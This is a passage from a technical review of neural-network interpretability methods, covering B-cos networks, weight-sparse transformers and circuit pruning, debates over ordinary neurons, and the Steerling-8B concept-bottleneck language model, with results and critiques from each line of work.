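The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. The last column is for ordinary networks that Arya, Rao and colleagues converted into B-cos networks after training (*B-cosification*, 2024). ResNet and DenseNet are convolutional networks, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
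| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, longer original training | 80.9 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ViT, tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| ViT, base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| ViT with convolutional first layers, large | 77.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 |

Most B-cos networks trained from scratch lose a point or two of accuracy compared with ordinary versions of the same networks. The smallest transformer loses ten points, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network with a carefully tuned training procedure, loses five. The original B-cos networks also took up to 60% longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size, though Böhle and colleagues expected better code to reduce this difference.

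The maps were tested on grids of nine pictures, each of a different class. The score was the share of the positive contribution to each class that came from the picture of that class, so an even spread would score 11%. The maps from a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2%. Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, scored about 57% on the same network and 27% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The transformers scored 70% to 87% on grids of four, where an even spread would score 25%.

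This is good evidence that the maps distinguish between classes, but it doesn't directly test whether they are correct. If a network takes some of its evidence for "goldfinch" from the neighbouring picture of a truck, a correct map has to show this and loses points for it. The grids also contain only pictures that the network had classified correctly and with high confidence.

The advantage can disappear when the task is to outline a region within one picture. In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), built-in maps scored 1.6% for overlap on one task, compared with 15.6% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network. Two modified B-cos designs reached 2.8% and 4.6%. The overlap score favours Grad-CAM's broad regions over maps of scattered pixels, but a radiologist who wants to know where to look might also find a broad region more useful.

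### Converting a trained network

Arya and colleagues observed that an ordinary network is almost a B-cos network with B = 1, except that it has biases. To convert one, they first make changes that preserve its output. For example, they halve the first layer's weights for red, green and blue, and copy the halved weights with the opposite sign to the three new channels. Then they set B to 2, delete the biases and train the network further to recover its performance. Increasing B and removing the biases gradually also worked, but brought little benefit.

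A converted ResNet-18 scored 47.2% on the grid test when it kept its biases and 87.6% without them, with no loss of accuracy.

Later B-cos networks don't scale the weights to length 1, although the original argument for alignment relied on that. In these networks, a normalisation layer often follows the B-cos unit and rescales its output, which cancels any change in the length of the weights. The cosine factor alone must then push the weights to align with the input.

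On average, the converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. More than two-thirds of that gain came from three small transformers, which had done badly when trained from scratch. Ten of the twelve converted networks matched the accuracy of their from-scratch versions, on average 5.2 times faster, not counting the original training. The other two, the largest transformers with convolutional first layers, did not. Five converted networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones they started from, but the ordinary ones didn't get the extra training. The ResNet-50 in the third row of the table, however, lost 3.6 points when converted, and a B-cos version with a long training run of its own was more accurate.

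Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, training the new version to reproduce the original's internal description of each picture. Its accuracy stayed fairly close to the original's. The maps explaining its normal output were rather diffuse. The sharpest maps instead explained a weighted average that favoured the parts of the picture most similar to the caption, and they are exact only for that average.

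### Words instead of pixels

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) converted BERT, a language model often used to classify text, to B-cos units. The researchers removed the biases, set B to 1.5, and trained the model to use the new units and perform its new task at the same time. A word's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the numbers that represent it. Accuracy fell by at most about one point on news topics and hate speech, but from 94.1% to 89.9% on film reviews. Accuracy on film reviews reached 91.8% when they trained the converted model for 20 more rounds on general text before training it on the task.

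Wang and colleagues tested the explanations by masking the highest-scoring words and recording how far the predicted class's probability fell. On film reviews, the drop scored 75.3 with the built-in explanations and 70.1 when LIME chose the words for the same model. The best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT scored 58.3, though that comparison also reflects differences between the two models. In another test, they joined passages from different classes, much like the picture grids. On film reviews, a post-hoc method applied to ordinary BERT did slightly better on this test than the built-in explanations, at 71.3 against 70.3, although they call the built-in explanations consistently more faithful. The post-hoc method took 37 seconds to explain 100 reviews, compared with 0.08 seconds for the built-in explanations.

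Five students rated explanations of 50 predictions and found the built-in ones easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning. These ratings are encouraging, but people can agree with a false explanation.

Stronger alignment made one bias worse in the hate-speech data, where 49% of test examples with the word "black" carried the positive label. Ordinary BERT gave that label to 53% of them, while the B-cos model gave it to 57% with B at 1.5 and 74% with B at 2.5. A high B concentrates the decision on fewer words, which shortens the explanation but can leave the model with less context. Wang and colleagues suggest that clearer explanations could help people find such biases, but they didn't test this. They also tested only models that classify text, not models that generate it.

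### What an exact sum leaves out

Exactness is easier to get than it sounds. Any function f can be written as a weighted sum of its inputs if the weights may change with the input. One choice is

$$W(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x^{\top}$$

which always gives W(x)x = f(x). These weights even align perfectly with the input, yet the resulting map only shows which input values are large. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had already warned that a model with freely varying weights is "surely no more interpretable" than any other deep network. They proposed a penalty that keeps the weights nearly constant for similar inputs, so that the model behaves like a linear one in the neighbourhood of each example.

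The output of an ordinary language model can also be written as a nearly exact weighted sum of its input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the non-linear parts of models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 at the values they take for one text. Without retraining, the resulting matrices reproduced the model's final internal values with an error of about one part in a million, but each text needs its own matrices.

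The weights in a B-cos network also change with the input, so a zero contribution, like a flat gradient, doesn't mean that the network ignores the input. In the tiny network above, unit A gives 1.8, and the input 4 contributes exactly zero to it. Setting that input to zero raises the output to 3, because the remaining input matches A's weights perfectly and the cosine rises from 0.6 to 1. The weighted sum doesn't include this effect because it holds the cosine fixed. B-cos explanations therefore satisfy Madsen and colleagues' nativeness condition, but they don't generally satisfy agreement when someone edits the input.

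Böhle and colleagues argue that exactness isn't enough, because ordinary networks with piecewise linear units also have exact summaries, apart from the biases, and people can't read them. They also stress that their pictures show the matrix the network effectively applies, and aren't just convincing illustrations. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the method to networks that process graphs, argues that alignment gives the sum "genuine interpretive content beyond formal exactness". A B-cos unit responds strongly only when its input resembles its weights, so a strong response means that the input contains a pattern the unit learned.

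That reply is convincing for a single unit, whose learned weights stay the same for every picture. It is weaker for a map of the whole network, which multiplies many layers of such weights by cosines that depend on the picture. The map can show that a bird's head raised the logit for "goldfinch", but not whether colour, shape or traces of image compression mattered, or why the network learned to use the head. Böhle and colleagues' maps revealed several units that responded to watermarks, but someone would still have to check the training pictures to learn whether watermarks were more common in some classes than in others.

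*FaCT* (2025) places sparse autoencoders between B-cos layers, so that each class logit is an exact sum of contributions from learned concepts, and each concept's activation is an exact sum of contributions from pixels. If a concept responds to wheels, a reader can see how much it added to the logit for "bicycle" and which pixels activated it. People still have to work out what each concept represents.

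## Language models with almost all weights set to zero

A B-cos map shows which pixels or words raised a logit, but not the steps in between. To make those steps readable, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly every weight is zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and a person can follow them (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

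The models are transformers, like most current language models. A transformer stores a long list of numbers for each token in the text, and each position in the list is called a channel. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and layers of neurons, called MLP layers, work on each token separately. Every head and neuron reads from the channels and adds its result back to them. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each neuron reads all the channels, often thousands of them.

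### Superposition

Many neurons are hard to understand because they respond to several things that seem unrelated, such as cat heads and the fronts of cars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) discuss a possible reason, called superposition, in *Softmax Linear Units*. A network may have more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses the same neurons for different concepts.

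For example, two neurons can hold three concepts. Suppose a network stores "cat" as the values (1, 0), "car" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "guitar" as (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the neurons' values by that concept's pattern, adds up the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only "cat" is present, the check for "cat" gives 1 and the other two give 0. If "cat" and "car" are both present, the neurons' values add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for "cat" and "car" each give about 0.5 instead of 1. The network makes this error only when concepts occur together, which is rare for most pairs. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its value alone isn't enough to tell which one is present.

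Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to discourage superposition by changing the function that turns a layer's inputs x into its neurons' outputs:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax makes the neurons compete. Inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give an output of about 3.8 for the first neuron and 0 for the others. Inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.25 each. A concept represented by one neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread over four neurons loses three-quarters.

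With this change alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the model performed like one 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size. Some of them then judged neurons from models with and without SoLU, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. SoLU raised the share of neurons judged interpretable from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers and 50 billion parameters.

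The normalisation step also partly defeats the purpose, because it can enlarge the four outputs of 0.25 again and let through a concept spread over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of its weak responses were to unrelated words. Their test had considered only strong responses, and they later added a note saying that this had made them more pessimistic about it.

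### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues restricted the connections between neurons. After each training step, the program keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it keeps two of the four weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7, the result is 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The program still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if the next update makes it large enough.

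Training starts with a dense model and gradually tightens the limit on nonzero weights, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network. The model's table of which token tends to follow which stays dense, because people can read it easily and the sparse weights then don't have to store the same information.

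Gao and colleagues expected that a neuron with few connections couldn't easily spread a concept over many channels. But like other architectural constraints, the limit on nonzero weights doesn't guarantee that a neuron represents anything a person would recognise.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Even a very sparse model has too many connections to read one by one, so Gao and colleagues looked for the circuit behind one task at a time. They trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

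The parts of a circuit are nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the main list. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit, the program gives every node i an adjustable number τ<sub>i</sub>, keeps the node if that number is positive, and minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\tau) + k \sum_i \mathbf{1}[\tau_i > 0]$$

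The first term is the cross-entropy on the task, and the second adds a penalty of k for every node kept. The choice between keeping and removing a node has no useful gradient, so the program uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

Gao and colleagues remove a node by freezing it at its average value over the training data (mean ablation), so that it no longer passes on anything about the particular text. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they could find with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. They measure interpretability by the number of edges in these circuits, averaged over the tasks.

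In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well overall, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

Counting edges favours the sparse model somewhat. If ten neurons in a dense model read from ten channels, 100 connections link them, however simple the computation. In a sparse model, ten neurons and ten channels might have only a dozen connections between them.

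Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. Training for longer improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### Closing strings and counting brackets

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In its first step, two neurons respond to the token that opens the string. One detects quotation marks and is positive for either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

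In the second step, an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. An attention head multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each token so far, turns the products into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. For example, if the query is 5 and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, the opening mark gets 94% of the weight. If the mark's value is +1 for double and −1 for single, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94. A positive output raises the logit for a double mark, and a negative output raises the logit for a single mark.

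In this account the query is always the same, which is nearly true of the real model. Fixing the query at a constant for all training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

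The bracket counter determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far. The model uses this average to measure how deeply the list is nested. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model outputs two brackets if the average is above it.

This mechanism can fail because the average also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 distinguishes them. But two opening brackets in 20 tokens also give 0.1. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list.

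They tested these predictions on the whole model, not just the circuit. The errors followed the value of the channel that holds the average. This is more specific evidence than the failure on long lists, which someone might have guessed from the model's small size without seeing the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

The bracket counter is also more complicated than this description suggests. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task. They say the same of the third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

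### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Modern chips get most of their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers. When the nonzero weights are scattered, a chip either wastes time multiplying zeros or uses much slower hardware. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models will probably never match the efficiency of dense ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both problems.

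They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with a bridge between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder f<sub>i</sub>, which translates the dense model's internal values h<sub>i</sub><sup>d</sup> into the sparse model's values h<sub>i</sub><sup>s</sup>, and a decoder g<sub>i</sub>, which translates back. One term of the loss measures the translation errors:

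$$\sum_i \Big[\text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),\, h_i^{s}\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),\, h_i^{d}\big)\Big]$$

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the values. Two more terms measure whether the models are interchangeable. To compute them, the program runs one model up to layer i, translates its values, finishes the calculation in the other model, and penalises any difference from the dense model's normal output. This training goes further than distillation from outputs alone.

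In a test with two four-layer models, Gao and colleagues used a text containing a double quotation mark. They edited the sparse model's channel for the type of mark as if the mark were single. When they translated this edit through the bridge, the dense model's probability of answering with a single mark rose steeply. A second edit, to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The edits show that a channel in the sparse model corresponds to something the dense model uses, but the dense model could still compute the type of mark in a different way.

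### Circuits that the model doesn't use

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiments in February 2026 with models trained on simple stories. The models had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, choose "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. On the two pronoun tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model, this time counted in nodes. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable.

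The researcher then checked whether the circuits showed what the full models were doing, starting with a nonsense task that the model had never learned. It had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruning program still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsense task was harder than the real one, which needed about ten nodes, but a model that had never learned the task should have no circuit for it. The program had in effect built a new ability out of the model's parts by choosing which nodes to remove.

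Another circuit left out a step that the full model relied on. When the full model chooses between "he" and "she", one of its attention heads attends from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head gives equal weight to every word. The circuit still works because the nodes that supply the head's values respond strongly only to names.

Some nodes changed meaning after pruning. One was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model. In the circuit for questions, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not. In the circuit, a third node's value at the last word showed the gender of the first name, but in the full model it did not. Labels given to these nodes by studying the circuit would therefore be wrong for the full model.

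The circuits also behaved differently from the full model on new examples. In a sentence like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be "her", to match the first name. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on this shortcut. The researcher ran the pruning program 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits had learned only the shortcut and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

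One reason may be the normalisation steps inside the model, which also complicated SoLU. Removing most nodes makes the internal values smaller, so normalisation enlarges whatever is left, and a few weak nodes can then determine the answer. When the researcher fixed the scale of each normalisation step at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. These circuits handled new examples better in a large model but worse in a smaller one.

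The researcher removed nodes by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Setting them to zero usually gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, though, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. The researcher blamed the pruning method and left open whether sparse training itself is promising.

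A commenter on the replication had seen the same thing in related work. In a large network, the effects of removing different nodes can cancel out, so a program that chooses which nodes to remove can get almost any result it is rewarded for. The commenter suggested removing random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or letting an adversary choose the worst subset. If the nodes are irrelevant, the answer should stay the same whichever subset is removed.

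Another commenter was less troubled by earlier findings that pruning can produce a working classifier even from a network with random weights. The commenter argued that if you search enough randomly shaped pieces of metal, you will eventually find a usable screw, and you can still tell what the screw is for by looking at it. The commenter took the findings to be a known effect, in which large random networks contain small parts that learn well. Someone replied that those parts still have to be trained, while the ones found by pruning work without any training, and the commenter conceded the point.

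Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other texts. They argued that mean ablation was good enough because an unnatural internal state should usually harm performance. The nonsense task undermines that argument, because the pruning program searches for the unnatural states that don't. Their account of the bracket counter is better supported, because it correctly predicted how the full model would behave.

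### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the pruning problem by setting one weight at a time to zero and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For each weight, they record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model then looks at those places and writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

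To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. If CE<sub>0</sub> is the normal loss, CE<sub>∅</sub> the loss without the weight, and CE<sub>f</sub> the loss with the weight restored where rule f applies, then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{CE_\varnothing - CE_0}$$

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, it recovers 0.9 of the increase. A second test restores the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover little. If the loss is then 2.008, the recovery is 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

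The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed. For the last column, a rule had to do well both on average and reliably over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories (from the replication) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories (from the replication) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
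| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The sparse models did far better on the strictest test, and the four models ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the rules. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights still lacked a reliable explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of all weights in the sparse models have explanations, which is true only if weights of zero count as explained.

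The comparison may also partly reflect differences in the size of each weight's effect, since tiny effects are hard to describe whatever their cause. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, about a quarter had reliable explanations. The dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large, because they spread their computation over many more weights.

Most of the rules concern a single token or its neighbours, and they describe when a weight matters but not what it does. They can still reveal structure within a neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and separate rules for its nine input weights distinguish cases such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

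### Sparse weights without simpler circuits

Deleting the least important weights from a finished network would take much less compute. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether this also makes circuits simpler, using vision transformers that classify photographs. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights and trained the networks further to recover their accuracy. For comparison, Zhang gave one dense network the same further training without deleting any weights.

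Zhang looked for the nodes behind each network's decisions about 100 kinds of object, and guarded against two of the problems from the replication. Zhang required the circuits to reproduce the network's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. Zhang also prevented normalisation steps from enlarging the remaining values more than they did in the full network, and compared circuits only after trimming them until they reproduced their networks' decisions equally well.

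Circuits in the pruned networks had about a third as many weights as those in the original network after 70% deletion, and about a ninth as many after 90%. But they had no fewer nodes. Circuits in the original network used 15.0% of the nodes on average, and those in four pruned networks used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The pruned networks' circuits had fewer weights only because the whole network had fewer left. Without the limit on normalisation, these circuits would have looked smaller.

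The weights did become more modular, splitting more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. By Zhang's measure, modularity rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights deleted, and to 1.03 with 90% deleted. More modular weights are therefore poor evidence that the decisions have become simpler.

This shows that a circuit can lose most of its edges without becoming simpler, which makes the 16-fold figure less impressive. It doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, whose models learned under the constraint and had up to 99.9% of their weights at zero. Deleting weights from a finished network leaves its neurons in place, with much the same functions. The replication's node counts are better evidence that sparse training helps, although its author showed that those circuits could be wrong. Zhang also cites a method that rewrites a finished model's weights as combinations of sparse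 ones. It produced smaller circuits at equal fidelity and doesn't require training a new model from scratch.

### The case for ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption behind this work that the neurons of ordinary models are too tangled to read. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model with eight billion parameters, makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they kept about 200 neurons and froze the rest at their average activations, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. Freezing only those 200 removed nearly all of that preference.

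Earlier studies had found much larger circuits partly because they used the values an MLP layer adds to the channels, after the layer has mixed its neurons' outputs together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' outputs before the mixing, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method for scoring each neuron's contribution. Together, these changes made neuron circuits as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders.

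The researchers also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The program found 257 important neurons, from which they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the group for the general idea of a state didn't change the answer. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

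Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their circuits also contain only MLP neurons, whereas attention performs half the computation in Gao and colleagues' string circuit. Like Gao and colleagues, they tested circuits by freezing everything else at its average. But they chose neurons by estimated contribution rather than by searching for a combination that gave the right answer, so they had less opportunity to build a circuit the model doesn't use.

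Researchers at the company Goodfire make a broader claim. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

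Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations on each pass raised its loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they ablated neurons and replaced the strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions, the replacements reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

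*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, points out that the figure for ablation comes from only one model. It measures how many neurons each token needs in 23 models if the loss may rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Following a single prediction therefore means reading more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron is clear.

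testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that people wanted to understand these models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's responses to ordinary text may not hold there. The same concern applies to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules, which they tested on new text of the same kind.

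Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer one explanation of why neurons can seem more confusing than they are. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

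In the sparse model's string circuit, a reader can see every connection that leads to the answer, while an ordinary neuron with a clear description still has thousands of connections. But ordinary neurons are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text, and the neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. All of this worked on existing models, whereas a weight-sparse model of the same ability would currently take at least a hundred times as much compute to train and run.

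## A language model trained with 33,000 named concepts

Steerling-8B is a language model with about eight billion parameters that expresses the last step of its computation in terms of named concepts. Its weights are dense, so it avoids the enormous amount of compute that weight-sparse training requires, but the computation before the last step is as hard to interpret as in other models. Guide Labs released the weights in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published their technical report in June. Nearly all the evidence about the model comes from Guide Labs.

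Steerling writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model repeatedly fills in the token it is most confident about until the block is full, so it doesn't write strictly from left to right. During training, a random share of the tokens is hidden and the model learns to restore them. Madsen and colleagues chose this method, called masked diffusion, partly because it teaches the model what a missing token means, and they wanted to explain outputs by asking what would change if a word were absent.

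### Labelling the training text

A language model needs concepts for every subject people write about, far more than the 112 that can be enough for a concept bottleneck for birds. Madsen and colleagues built a library of concepts called Atlas, largely using other language models. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, each a few sentences long. Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, such as "shiny-mechanics" for a passage about Pokémon. This produced 14 million different tags.

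A program grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that Mistral-Small rated incoherent. Mistral-Small then named the remaining clusters, and further rounds merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 entries. Nearly all are topics, but about 125 are labels for things like tone and references to demographic groups.

A much smaller model learned to assign these concepts and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text. Mistral-Small also rated the results, on a scale where 2 means a concept is weakly present in a chunk and 3 means moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the smaller model's labels 2.94. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher. Even so, many of Steerling's training labels are only loosely related to the text.

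### What people made of the names

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept c, they listed the words w with the highest lift:

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

If "eviction" makes up 0.5% of the words in chunks labelled with tenancy law but only 0.001% of all words, its lift is 500. In the first part of the study, nine people saw only these word lists, for 100 concepts. They named each list and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. The answer was yes in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

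In the second part, eight people who didn't know where the names came from rated how well they fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. Mistral-Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the raters weren't approving every plausible name. Mistral-Small's lead was smaller for the lists that had made less sense in the first part, as one would expect if its names describe real patterns.

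The study is evidence that the names describe their word lists. It didn't test whether the labels were attached to the right passages, and it didn't involve Steerling, so it can't show that a variable inside the model represents the concept it is named after.

### Splitting the hidden state

As in PRISM, a matrix W turns the transformer's hidden state h into a logit for every token. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

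$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

Each known concept has a learned list of 4,096 numbers, K<sub>i</sub>, and an activation k<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h. The 101,196 unknown concepts work in the same way but have no labels, so the model can use them for whatever the library lacks. The residual is everything left over. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones enter the sum at any position. If W<sub>y</sub> is the row of W for token y, the token's logit is exactly

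$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose someone asks Steerling what matters most when renting a flat. For the token "rent", the known concepts contribute +2, the unknown concepts −1 and the residual +0.5, so the logit is 1.5. As in the toy goldfinch network, deleting one part while the others stay fixed removes exactly that part's contribution from the logit.

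However, the program computes the residual by subtracting the other two parts from h, so the three parts always add up to h. If the known concepts had contributed −3 instead of +2, the residual would have been 5.5 and the logit would still have been 1.5. Anyone could split an ordinary language model's hidden state this way, using any list of vectors, and the sum would be just as exact. So the exact sum doesn't show that the concepts matter to the model. Their importance depends on training, which randomly removes some of the residual so that the model learns not to rely on it.

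In *simulus shortform*, simulus commented briefly on the release, worrying that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have a causal effect at the last step, because deleting a concept's contribution changes the logits. But the transformer has already computed h by then, so the concepts might describe a decision without having affected how it was reached.

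Leaving out the residual would force every prediction through the concepts. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described such a design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* and reported only a small loss of accuracy. Madsen and colleagues later tried it in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, accuracy was about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing would score 25%. Madsen and colleagues judged the loss of accuracy too large and kept the residual.

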